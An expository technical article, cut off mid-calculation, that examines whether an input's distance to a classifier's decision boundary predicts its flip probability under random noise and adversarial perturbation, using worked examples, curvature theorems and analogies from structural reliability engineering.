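# Does distance to the decision boundary predict vulnerability to noise?

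## What boundary distance and noise vulnerability mean

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, so a tiny change to one of these inputs can switch the label. Researchers have long treated distance from the boundary as a measure of fragility, reasoning that an input near it needs only a small change to cross it. Some experiments seem to contradict this, because they found inputs at about the same distance that were not equally vulnerable. Judging the disagreement requires knowing what each side measured, because researchers use "vulnerable" in at least three senses and "noise" in more than one.

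### A classifier with two features

Suppose a machine sorts seeds into two kinds, A and B, from their length x₁ and width x₂ in millimetres. It computes two scores:

f_A = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4

f_B = 6 − x₁ − x₂

A seed 2.5 mm long and 1.5 mm wide scores 5.5 for A and 2 for B, so the machine labels it A. The scores tie wherever 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. Plotted with length on one axis and width on the other, these points form a straight line. The machine labels seeds on one side of the line A and seeds on the other side B.

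An image classifier works the same way with many more axes. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, so the classifier's decision boundary is a surface in 3,072 dimensions. For a neural network, that surface generally bends. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition, describing the boundary as the set of inputs where two labels share the top score.

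### Distance, and the choice of ruler

The boundary distance of an input x is the length of the smallest change that switches its predicted label. Write ŷ(x) for the predicted label and δ for the change:

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) }

Here "inf" means the smallest such length, or the value the lengths approach when the smallest perturbation ends exactly on a tie. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, credit this definition to Szegedy and colleagues, who did early work on such perturbations. They prove that it equals the geometric distance from x to the boundary.

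The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring the change to each feature, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, regardless of how many other features change.

For a straight boundary, the L2 distance is the score gap (the difference between the two highest scores) divided by the length of the vector of weights. The seed's score gap is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 and the weights are 3 and 4, a vector of length 5, so the seed lies 0.7 mm from the boundary. The shortest route to the boundary takes 0.42 mm off the seed's length and 0.56 mm off its width. The L-infinity distance is the score gap divided by the sum of the weights, 7, which gives 0.5 mm. Taking 0.5 mm off both measurements therefore puts the seed on the boundary.

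L2 and L-infinity are both valid ways to measure distance to the boundary. With a single straight boundary, the choice hardly matters because both norms rank all inputs in the same order. With other boundaries, the order can change. Suppose input P lies 1 unit from a vertical stretch of boundary, and input Q lies 1.2 units from a stretch running at 45 degrees. Q is farther away in L2. In L-infinity, P is still 1 unit away but Q is only about 0.85 away, because changing two features by 0.85 each moves the input 1.2 units diagonally. The gap between the norms also grows with the number of features. A change that moves all 3,072 numbers of a small image by the same amount is about 55 times as long in L2 as in L-infinity. A claim that two inputs are "equally far" from the boundary therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

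Researchers often use the score gap in place of distance because computing it takes only one run of the classifier. But the gap is a difference between outputs and has no fixed relation to distances in the input space. Multiplying both of the seed machine's scores by ten raises the gap from 3.5 to 35 without moving the boundary or changing any seed's label. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a related measure, the probability the network assigns to the right label minus the probability it assigns to the most probable wrong label. This measure always lies between −1 and 1, but it is still a difference between outputs.

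### Worst-case robustness

An input is robust in the worst case at radius ε if no perturbation of length ε or less switches its label. A single perturbation that switches the label makes the input non-robust in this sense, even if all the others are harmless.

An input's boundary distance, d(x), carries the same information as its results on the L2 test. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) counts landing exactly on the boundary as a switch, so an input passes at every radius smaller than d(x) and fails at every radius from d(x) upwards. Two inputs with the same exact L2 distance therefore pass and fail at exactly the same radii. This follows from the definitions, so an experiment could appear to contradict it only if someone had misjudged a distance or changed the norm partway through.

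Researchers often report worst-case robustness for a whole dataset as a probability, which can mislead. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines robust error as the probability that at least one perturbation within the bound makes the prediction wrong. The input is drawn at random, but the perturbation is still the worst available. The paper splits robust error into natural error, for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and boundary error, for inputs that some permitted perturbation can carry across the boundary, which by definition lie within the permitted distance of it.

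### Flip probability

Now suppose nobody is choosing the perturbation. The camera that measures the seeds is a little unsteady, and its errors fall at random. What matters then is how often the label changes. The flip probability of an input is the chance that noise drawn from a stated distribution switches its label:

p(x) = Pr( ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) ), with δ drawn from that distribution

Most recent papers instead report the chance that the label stays the same, which they call probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this quantity, defines it as the probability that a randomly perturbed input still receives its correct label. If the classifier labels the unperturbed input correctly, this is one minus the flip probability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the framework to Webb and colleagues (2018) and uses "probabilistic vulnerability"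 for the chance that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) explains the probability that an input keeps its label under perturbation as a frequency. If the same input is perturbed over and over, the share of trials in which the label holds approaches that probability. The probability can therefore be estimated by drawing many perturbations and counting how often the label holds. When flips are rare, this takes many more draws. An input that flips once in a million draws will usually show no flip in the first ten thousand, so researchers have built special estimators for inputs that almost never flip.

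Flip probability depends on the distribution of the noise as well as on the input and the classifier. For the same input, it can differ between Gaussian and uniform noise, and between small and large amounts of either. Zhang and colleagues argue that flip probability suits many applications better than a worst-case measure, because users need the risk to be acceptably low, not zero. This is reasonable for an unsteady camera, but less so when someone is trying to fool the system, since an adversary has no reason to choose perturbations at random.

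The seed lies 0.7 mm from the boundary in L2. If the camera's error is always 0.5 mm long, the label never changes, whatever the error's direction, because no error reaches the boundary. If the error is 1 mm long and every direction is equally likely, the label flips in about a quarter of cases, but that fraction depends on the boundary being straight. With a circular boundary of radius 0.7 mm around the seed, every 1 mm error would flip the label. If the boundary were instead the edge of a thin spike of B territory whose tip is 0.7 mm from the seed, almost none would. The distance is the same in all three cases, so for errors longer than 0.7 mm, distance alone barely constrains the flip probability, and estimating it requires an assumption about the boundary's shape.

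Fawzi and colleagues study random noise using a slightly different quantity. They pick a direction at random and measure how far one must move along it, forwards or backwards, before the label switches. For the seed, this distance is about 1.17 mm if only the length changes and 0.875 mm if only the width changes. If the direction runs parallel to the line, the label never switches. Their quantity is a length rather than a probability, but as with flip probability, nobody chooses the direction in order to switch the label.

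### Attack steps

The remaining meaning of vulnerability comes from adversarial attacks, optimisation procedures that search for a small perturbation to switch the label. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how changing each input feature would affect the classifier's loss, a measure of how badly the prediction fits the right label. It then moves every feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the permitted radius, PGD moves it back within the radius, and then it repeats the process. Another attack, DeepFool, approximates the scores as linear functions of the input at each iteration and moves the input to the point where those approximations are equal. The number of attack steps is the number of iterations an attack needs to switch the label.

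The number of iterations an attack needs is an appealing measure because it seems to reflect how hard an input is to attack. *Attack as Defense* (2021) treats an attack's iterations and running time as signs of an input's robustness, and uses them to detect inputs that have already been tampered with.

But the count depends heavily on the attack, even for the same seed and boundary. PGD crosses the boundary at the third iteration with steps of 0.2 mm and at the seventeenth with steps of 0.03 mm. DeepFool needs only one iteration because the scores are linear. If PGD can move each feature by at most 0.4 mm, it never crosses, and the count stops at the maximum the experimenter set.

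Wang and colleagues ran PGD against a real network on one image for up to 50 iterations. The loss stopped rising at about the fourteenth iteration and the label never switched, so the image scored 50 and looked safe. A modified PGD, with better step lengths and momentum, switched the label of the same image at its fifteenth iteration. Even with one attack and fixed settings, two inputs at equal distance from the boundary can need different numbers of steps, because the attack follows the local slope of the loss, which may not point towards the nearest part of the boundary.

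*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), a method that gives fragile training examples more weight, uses the least number of PGD iterations an attack needs to succeed as an approximation of boundary distance. Another paper uses the same count to measure vulnerability. A comparison of "distance" with "vulnerability" may therefore only compare the length of the perturbation an attack found with the number of iterations it took to find it.

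### What "noise" refers to

Noise here means a disturbance to the input at test time, when the classifier has finished training and its boundary is fixed. "Label noise" is a separate problem in which some training data has the wrong labels, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". Those errors affect what the classifier learns and therefore where its boundary ends up.

Noise can still mean two things. It can be a random draw from a distribution, as with the unsteady camera, or any small perturbation, including one that an attack has picked for its effect. Fawzi and colleagues distinguish a worst-case noise regime from a random one, but other papers are less careful. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) states the common assumption that samples close to the boundary "will be less tolerant to noise than those lying far from it". The paper studies robustness to adversarial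 perturbations, for which the statement is true by definition, but the statement needs an argument when the noise is random.

The same loose usage appears in the dispute over boundary distance. Xu and colleagues tie the vulnerability of a class to the share of its inputs that lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, report that inputs at similar distances can differ in vulnerability. Later work on robustness bias, meaning a difference in robustness between groups of inputs such as classes, presents these as contrary conclusions about vulnerability to noise. That work counts a network as robust to noise of a given size only if the label stays the same under every change that shifts each feature by no more than that size. This is worst-case robustness in the L-infinity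 norm, which involves no randomness.

Nayak and colleagues ran PGD and DeepFool on their images and counted the steps. They did not add random noise either. Their finding concerns how many iterations an attack takes to find a harmful perturbation, so it does not contradict the claim of Xu and colleagues, which concerns whether such a perturbation exists within a given radius. Neither paper's measure gives the probability that random noise will change the model's prediction for an input.

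## Theory: when distance fixes the effect of noise

Boundary distance exactly determines flip probability in one simple case, where the classifier has a single straight boundary and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every feature. Most of the theory concerns how far a classifier can depart from that case before this relationship changes much.

### A straight boundary and Gaussian noise

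The seed machine's scores tie along a straight line. Suppose the camera's error in each measurement is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation s. The combined error has a part parallel to the line and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part doesn't change the seed's distance from the line, so it cannot change the label. The label switches only when the perpendicular part points towards the line and is longer than the seed's distance d.

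The same split works with any number of features. Let u be the vector of length one that points from the input straight at the boundary. The perpendicular part of an error δ is

u·δ = u₁δ₁ + u₂δ₂ + … + uₙδₙ

A sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian. The variance of this one is s²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is just s² because u has length one. The perpendicular part therefore has standard deviation s whichever way the boundary runs, and however many features there are. The flip probability is the chance that such a draw exceeds d:

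p = Φ(−d/s)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, so Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z.

With s = 0.5, an input at distance 1 lies two standard deviations from the boundary and flips in 2.3% of draws. An input at distance 2 lies four standard deviations away and flips in about 0.003%, or once in roughly 32,000 draws. Doubling the distance cuts the flip probability by a factor of about 700. The seed, at 0.7 mm, would flip in about 8% of draws.

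Since Φ(−d/s) falls as d grows, inputs closer to the boundary are always more likely to flip, and inputs at the same distance are equally likely to flip. If the flip probability is known, the formula also gives the distance. For example, an input that flips in 1% of draws lies 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. These results assume that no second boundary is close enough for the noise to cross. A classifier with ten labels may have several boundaries around an input, and each adds to the chance that noise changes the label.

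Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, analyse two equally common classes that each form a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread. The best possible classifier for this problem has a straight boundary halfway between the two centres. Its log-odds for one class over the other equal the signed distance from the boundary times a constant, so the score gap is an exact substitute for distance in this model.

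Panahi and colleagues also show that the predicted probability changes fastest at the boundary in the two-class model. With three or more classes, the output can instead change more slowly at a boundary than on either side. How fast the output changes is a separate matter from how often noise flips the label. An input right beside a straight boundary switches label in almost half of all draws, however slowly the output changes there.

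### The square root of the dimension

The formula uses s, the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, but the size of an adversarial perturbation is usually given as its total length. These differ greatly in high dimensions. The squared length of Gaussian noise in n dimensions is a sum of n terms that average s² each, so the length is close to s√n. Only a component of typical size s is perpendicular to the boundary.

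The smallest adversarial perturbation lies entirely along the perpendicular to the boundary, so its length is d, the distance to the boundary. If random noise has standard deviation s in each of n coordinates, its part along the perpendicular is typically about s long, while the whole perturbation is about √n times s. For the perpendicular part to be about d long, s must be about d, which makes the whole perturbation about √n times d. For a small colour image with n = 3,072, random noise must therefore be about 55 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to move the image a similar distance along the perpendicular.

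"Similar reach" here means a flip probability of 16%, which is Φ(−1). When the noise is 28 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, the flip probability is 2.3%. When it is ten times as long, the noise changes the label about once in 67 million draws. A classifier can therefore be very vulnerable to adversarial perturbations and still tolerate visible random noise. Distance can still predict which inputs are more vulnerable to random noise, because with a straight boundary the factor of √n is the same for every input. The factor changes how much noise the inputs tolerate but not how they rank.

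### Random and semi-random noise

Trained networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues extended the argument to cover them, for cases ranging from random noise to the worst case. They pick m directions at random and find the smallest perturbation within the span of those directions that changes the label. The size of this perturbation is their distance along a single random direction when m = 1, and the worst-case distance when m = n, since any perturbation is then allowed. They call the cases in between semi-random noise.

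When the boundary is flat, the shortest path to it is along u, but the attacker can use only the part of u that lies within the permitted combinations. That part has a length close to √(m/n), so the attacker must move about √(n/m) times the true distance to the boundary. If m is 1% of n, the factor is only 10, so even a little freedom to choose a direction makes noise much more harmful.

Write r for the length of the perturbation the attacker finds. The theorem for flat boundaries is

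√ζ₁ · √(n/m) · d ≤ r ≤ √ζ₂ · √(n/m) · d

The bounds hold with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)τ, where L is the number of labels and τ is a small number set in advance. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and τ but not on n or the input. At τ = 0.05 and m of 250 or more, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3, so the bounds put r within about 15% of the prediction.

For purely random noise the bounds are much looser. At m = 1 and the same τ, they run from 0.31 to 33 times √n · d. Some of this range comes from the proof, but much of it is real, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, half of all random lines reach a flat boundary within about 82 times its distance. One in twenty reaches it within 28 times that distance, and one in twenty reaches it only after more than about 880 times. This spread comes entirely from the choice of line, so it is the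 same for any two inputs at the same distance.

To handle curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it there and stays on one side. They do this for both sides and keep the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. The curvature κ is one divided by that radius, so a flat boundary has κ = 0 and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. They apply the definition to each pair of labels separately, because the corners where three labels meet have infinite curvature even in a linear classifier.

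Their theorem then requires

κ · d ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/n)

for every pair of labels whose boundary is close enough to matter, with d the distance to that pair's boundary. If the condition holds, r still grows as √(n/m) times the boundary distance, with somewhat wider constants.

A rough calculation shows where m/n comes from. A perturbation of length √(n/m) · d moves the input almost entirely sideways. Over a sideways distance ℓ, a boundary with curvature κ bends away from a straight line by about κℓ²/2, which here is κd²n/(2m). The bend is small compared with d only if κd is small compared with m/n.

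This condition is very strict for random noise. With m = 1, n = 3,072 and τ = 0.05, the tightest bend anywhere on the boundary must have a radius of at least about 17 million times the input's distance. A trained network probably doesn't meet that requirement. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and it covers the worst-case boundary that the definition of curvature allows. A network can violate it and still behave as predicted, so experiments are needed as well as the theorem.

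Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers that are now dated: LeNet, a small network trained once on handwritten digits (MNIST) and once on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on the ImageNet photographs. For each of 1,000 images, they drew random directions, searched for the smallest perturbation that switched the label, and divided its length by the predicted length, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 as m fell from n to n/100.

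An average near 1 could hide large differences between images, so the spread matters more in judging whether distance fixes vulnerability. At m = n/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 for the digits, 0.19 for the small photographs, and 0.06 and 0.08 for the two ImageNet networks. The digit images have 784 pixels, so the attacker had only about eight directions, and the random choice of those directions would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 even if the boundary were perfectly flat. On ImageNet the attacker had roughly 1,500 directions, and their random choice accounts for only about 0.02. The small remainder may come from real differences between images or from errors in the search. After adjusting for distance, the images tested on the ImageNet networks needed nearly the same amount of semi-random noise.

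But the tests stopped at n/100. The paper illustrates purely random noise on only one image, a cauliflower that VGG-F relabelled as an artichoke. Fawzi and colleagues also did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each through the smallest adversarial perturbation and one random direction. The slices looked nearly straight except where the boundaries of different labels met. That is encouraging, but such a slice can easily miss a sharp bend in another direction.

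*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures curvature in many-dimensional subspaces centred on dataset samples, using a method intended to correct errors in earlier ones. It reports that adversarial training increases boundary distance and reduces curvature. The condition above depends on the product κ · d, which the first change raises and the second lowers. Adversarial training therefore brings a network closer to the flat case only if it reduces curvature by a larger factor than it increases distance.

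### Other kinds of random noise

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) fix a flip probability ε, such as 1.5%, and ask how strong the noise must be to reach it. They first consider noise drawn uniformly from all perturbations whose Lp norm is at most some radius. The Lp norm adds up the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root. As p goes to infinity, the norm becomes the L-infinity norm, and the noise resembles the error from rounding every pixel. At p = 1, the noise is sparse, like scattered black and white specks.

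For a straight boundary with weight vector w, the radius needed is the boundary distance, measured in the same Lp norm, multiplied by

n^(1/p) · ‖w‖ₚ′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1

The theorem gives this up to constants that depend on ε, for small enough ε. With p = 2 the factor is √n again. With the L-infinity norm it is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean norm of w. This equals 1 if the classifier uses a single feature, √n if it weights every feature equally, and about 0.8√n if the weights point in a random direction. Square-root growth is therefore typical for L-infinity noise, but a classifier that relies on a few features lacks most of this protection.

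The factor depends on the weights but not on the input. So for a single straight boundary, ranking inputs by how much noise they tolerate gives the same order for all these kinds of noise, even though the amounts change.

Franceschi and colleagues also allow Gaussian noise with unequal or correlated errors, described by a covariance matrix Σ. With a straight boundary, the exact formula still holds if s is replaced by √(uᵀΣu), the standard deviation of the noise along u. All inputs on the same side of a straight boundary share the same u, but u varies when the boundary is curved, so inputs at equal distances can then have different flip probabilities if the noise is stronger in some directions.

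For networks, they replace the curvature condition with an assumption called "locally approximately flat". It uses the plane that touches the boundary at its nearest point to the input, and two parallel planes that are closer to the input and farther from it by a fraction γ of the distance. The boundary must stay between the outer two planes throughout a region around the input. It can have kinks, which matters because many networks compute piecewise linear functions. The lower bound on the noise level is then multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper bound by 1 + γ.

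The region where the boundary must be nearly flat has to be large enough to contain the noise, so for p = 2 its radius is some multiple of √n · d. For a small colour image, this region is tens of times wider than the distance to the boundary.

Even when the boundary is nearly flat, distance doesn't fix the flip probability exactly, and the relative uncertainty is greater when flips are rare. Suppose γ is 0.1, so that the boundary's position is uncertain by 10%, and practically all the noise stays within the region. With s = 0.5, an input at distance 1 then flips in between 1.4% and 3.6% of draws, compared with 2.3% for an exactly flat boundary. At distance 2, the range is about 0.0005% to 0.016%, a thirtyfold difference.

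Franceschi and colleagues first tested the formula on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Using 1,000 images for each p, they increased the noise until 1.5% of draws switched the label, and fitted one constant, 0.72, to make the formula match. They kept 0.72 when they applied the formula to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, and the predictions stayed close to the measured noise levels for every p they tried. Keeping the constant makes this a fair test, since refitting it could have hidden a mismatch. But the comparison across p groups the images together, so it provides little evidence about whether distance ranks one image correctly against another.

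Their test of rounding comes closer to that. For each of 8,000 ImageNet images, they found the smallest number of bits per colour value at which VGG-19 still gave the image the same label, and plotted it against the image's L-infinity distance to the decision boundary. The theory predicts that an image twice as far from the boundary needs one bit fewer, and they report that this was a good approximation. Most images kept their label at three bits, which visibly degrades a photograph. Rounding is only roughly random, though they added dithering, a small disturbance that breaks up visible bands of colour.

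In one test, Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, keeping the total amount the same for each of 30,000 images. At a flip probability of 15%, the theory puts the noise level between half and twice √n times the boundary distance. Most of the results fell in that range, but images with many white pixels tolerated more noise than the upper limit. They suggest the likely reason is that white pixels often belong to the background. The theory assumes that the direction to the boundary is unrelated to which pixels are noisy, and that assumption probably fails here.

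### Small noise and smooth boundaries

Any smooth boundary looks flat from close enough, so the formula for a flat boundary should become accurate as the noise shrinks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, which is mainly about how many labelled examples a classifier needs. They assume two equally common labels, a smooth boundary of finite extent, and inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They shrink each input slightly and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s per feature, choosing the amount of shrinkage so that noisy inputs have the same distribution as clean ones. Noise sensitivity is the chance that this changes the label of a randomly drawn input.

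In the proof, an input at distance d from the boundary has a flip probability whose leading term is Φ(−d/s), exactly as if the boundary were flat. Adding this up over the inputs on both sides gives

average flip probability = √(2/π) · G · s + terms of order s²

where G is the density of inputs added up over the whole boundary. The shape of the boundary affects the first term only through G. Bending enters separately in the terms of order s², which become negligible as s shrinks.

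The paper also shows that for small s, the share of inputs within distance s of the boundary is about 2Gs. Together, the two results imply that the average flip probability is about 40% of the share of inputs within one noise standard deviation of the boundary. For a flat boundary through the centre of the distribution and s = 0.1, about 8% of inputs lie that close and 3.2% flip. For small noise, counting the inputs near the boundary is therefore enough to predict how often the classifier's label will change overall.

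The theorem averages over inputs as well as noise. As s shrinks, nearly all the flips come from inputs within a few noise standard deviations of the boundary, so the theorem covers inputs whose distance shrinks along with the noise. For a single input at a fixed distance, the formula may remain inexact, because a bend in the boundary can multiply the flip probability by a factor that does not approach 1 as the noise shrinks. The theorem also assumes that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which images do not.

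How small the noise must be also depends on the number of features. Noise with standard deviation s moves an input about s√n sideways. Over that distance, a boundary that bends equally in every direction departs from a flat one by about κs²n/2. That departure must be small compared with s, so s must be well below 2/(κn). When m = 1, Fawzi and colleagues need d to be small on a similar scale, and their constants make the requirement stricter. With 3,072 features, the noise in each feature must be well under 1/1,500 of the radius of the bend for the flat formula to apply.

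## Theory: how equal distances give unequal flip rates

The formula Φ(−d/s) holds only if the boundary is flat across the region the noise reaches. If the boundary bends or turns a corner, or if another boundary is close by, inputs at the same distance can flip at very different rates. This is easiest to see by fixing the distance and the noise and changing only the boundary's shape.

### Four boundaries at distance 1

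An input to a two-feature classifier might lie at distance 1 from the decision boundary. If each feature gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, the nearest point of the boundary is two standard deviations away.

If the boundary is flat, the formula gives

Φ(−1/0.5) = Φ(−2) = 2.3%

Now add a parallel boundary at distance 1 on the opposite side, so that the input sits in the middle of a strip. No single error can cross both boundaries, so the two chances add up:

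2 × Φ(−2) = 4.6%

Next, suppose the other label covers only a quarter of the plane, and the corner of that quarter points straight at the input from distance 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees so that they run parallel to the two edges. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so its parts along the new axes are still independent with standard deviation 0.5. The corner lies 1/√2, or 0.707, away along each axis, and the label flips only if both parts of the error exceed that amount:

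Φ(−0.707/0.5)² = Φ(−1.414)² = 0.0786² = 0.6%

Finally, let the boundary be a circle of radius 1 around the input. Any error longer than 1 now flips the label, whatever its direction. With two features, the chance that the error is longer than r is exp(−r²/2s²), which gives

exp(−1/0.5) = exp(−2) = 13.5%

The input in the circle flips 22 times as often as the one facing the corner, at the same distance and under the same noise. With two features, no boundary at distance 1 can produce more flips than the circle, because an input at that distance keeps its label under every change shorter than 1. The flip rate has no lower limit above zero, because the other label's region could be an arbitrarily thin spike.

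The boundary's shape can even reverse a ranking by distance. With the corner moved in to a distance of 0.8, its input flips in 1.7% of draws. With the circle widened to a radius of 1.2, its input flips in 5.6% of draws, although it is 1.5 times as far from the boundary.

Structural engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. They estimate how often random loads and material strengths will make a structure fail, and the surface where failure begins corresponds to the decision boundary. As Broccardo and Royset describe in *Beyond the Design Point* (2026), engineers first convert the random quantities into independent standard normal variables. The distance from the centre to the nearest failure point is then an index of safety, and Φ of minus that distance is the usual first estimate of the failure probability.

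*FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a case similar to the strip, in which the boundary is a parabola that passes the centre on both sides, at distances of about 2.91 and 3.09. A flat boundary at the nearer point alone would give a failure probability of 0.18%. Combining flat boundaries at both points gives 0.282%, and 100 million random draws gave 0.302%. The nearer point accounts for about three-fifths of the failures, and most of the rest come from the second point, which is only slightly farther away.

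A classifier with many labels can have many such points. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the exact flip probability for any number of flat boundaries. Adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count some noise draws more than once, because one draw can cross several boundaries. The paper's formula avoids this by using a normal distribution with one dimension per rival label, whose correlations depend on the angles between the boundaries.

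Those angles can change the flip probability a good deal. Suppose an input has nine rival labels, each with a flat boundary at distance 1, and s is still 0.5. The flip probability is about 2.3% if the nine boundaries nearly coincide, and 1 − 0.977⁹, or about 19%, if they are all at right angles to each other. The right-angle case requires at least nine features, so the 13.5% limit for two features doesn't apply. In the networks that Han and colleagues examined, the boundaries were far from perpendicular to each other, so the simple product wouldn't be exact.

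### The same distance in 100 dimensions

Keep the distance at 1, reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 0.2 per feature, and give the classifier 100 features. For a flat boundary the number of features makes no difference:

Φ(−1/0.2) = Φ(−5) = 0.0000003

That is about 3 flips in 10 million draws. If the boundary is instead a sphere of radius 1 around the input, the label flips whenever the whole error is longer than 1. The squared length of the error divided by s² is a sum of 100 squared standard normal variables, which averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. The label stays the same only if this sum is below 1/0.2² = 25, which happens about once in a thousand trillion draws. So although both inputs are at distance 1 from the boundary, one practically never flips and the other practically always does.

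With the same distance and noise, the flip probability changes with the number of features as follows.

| Features | Flat boundary | Sphere around the input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00003% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.00003% | 46% |
| 50 | 0.00003% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.00003% | practically 100% |

The typical length of the error, s√n, grows with the number of features and reaches 2 here, twice the radius of the sphere. The error's component perpendicular to a flat boundary still has a standard deviation of only 0.2. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* (Alibrandi, Alani and Koh, 2015) describes random samples in high dimensions as concentrated where a very thin shell meets a slab around its equator. The shell is thin because nearly all the errors have about the same length. They lie near the equator because very little of an error's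 length points toward the pole, whichever direction one picks as the pole. A sphere of radius 1 lies well inside the shell, so the noise nearly always crosses it. A flat boundary at distance 1 lies outside the slab, so the noise rarely crosses it.

More dimensions also lower the bottom of the range of flip rates. If the other label covers the 100-dimensional version of the quarter-plane, with its corner pointing at the input from distance 1, the label flips only when all 100 components of the error exceed 0.1. The probability of that is Φ(−0.5)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵¹.

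Similarly, *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) warns that the usual assumption that the neighbourhood of the nearest failure point dominates the failure probability may be wrong in high dimensions. Most of that probability can come from regions where each point is improbable but the volume is enormous, a point the paper takes from work by Katafygiotis and Zuev.

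### Gentle bends

Nobody expects a trained network to draw a tight sphere around each photograph. A more realistic worry is a boundary that bends only slightly, but does so in many directions at once. For this case engineers use a correction that Karl Breitung derived in 1984, which *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) sets out. In the terms used here, it multiplies the flat-boundary result by one factor for each sideways direction:

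p ≈ Φ(−d/s) × ∏ (1 − dκᵢ)^(−1/2)

Here κᵢ is the curvature in direction i at the nearest point. It is positive if the boundary bends around the input and negative if it bends away. The approximation improves as d/s grows. The correction factors don't depend on the noise level, so they don't approach 1 as the noise shrinks.

Suppose the boundary curves around the input with a radius of 10, ten times the input's distance from the boundary. For one direction, the factor is 0.9^(−1/2), an increase of about 5%. For 99 directions, the factors multiply to about 180.

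That makes flip rates very different on the two sides of a sphere. For example, in 100 dimensions, one input might lie just inside a sphere of radius 10 and another just outside, both at distance 1 from the surface, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 per feature. The sideways part of the error has a length of about 2. Over that length the sphere curves by about 2²/(2 × 10) = 0.2, towards the inside input and away from the outside one. The inside input therefore needs a perpendicular error of only about 0.8 (four standard deviations) to flip, while the outside input needs about 1.2 (six). After allowing for small variations in the sideways length, their flip probabilities are about 4 in 100,000 and 1.4 in a billion, so the inside input flips roughly 27,000 times as often. With two features and small noise, the difference would be about 10%.

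Distance is still useful despite the ratio of 27,000, because flip probability is so sensitive to distance that moving a flat boundary from 1.2 to 0.8 would produce the same ratio. In this example, distance would still put an inside and an outside input in the right order whenever their distances differed by more than about 0.4. Ranking inputs by distance is therefore much safer than estimating flip probabilities from it.

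Bends can also cancel out. If the boundary curves towards the input in half of the 99 directions and away from it in the other half, with the same radius of 10, the flip probability is only about 30% higher than for a flat boundary. The flip probability depends more on the net bending than on the sharpest bend. This is one reason why Fawzi and colleagues' condition on the sharpest bend anywhere is stricter than necessary for many boundaries.

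Breitung argues in *Is it time to adjust the sails?* that a correct approximation requires finding every point that ties for nearest and using the shape of the surface around each. Even that is not enough in high dimensions, he argues, because the approximations become less efficient.

### Noise that is stronger in some directions

So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction. When it isn't, even inputs at the same distance from a flat boundary can flip at different rates.

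As before, u is the unit vector that points straight at the boundary, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of the error in each feature, and its other entries record how the errors in two features vary together. With two features, the variance of the noise along u is

uᵀΣu = u₁²Σ₁₁ + u₂²Σ₂₂ + 2u₁u₂Σ₁₂

and its square root takes the place of s in the flat-boundary formula:

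p = Φ(−d / √(uᵀΣu))

The seed is 0.7 mm from its boundary, and the components of u have magnitudes 0.6 and 0.8. If the camera's errors in length and width are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, the flip probability is about 8%.

Now suppose the camera's height above the belt wavers, so that length and width tend to come out too large together or too small together. With a correlation of 0.8, Σ₁₂ is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and

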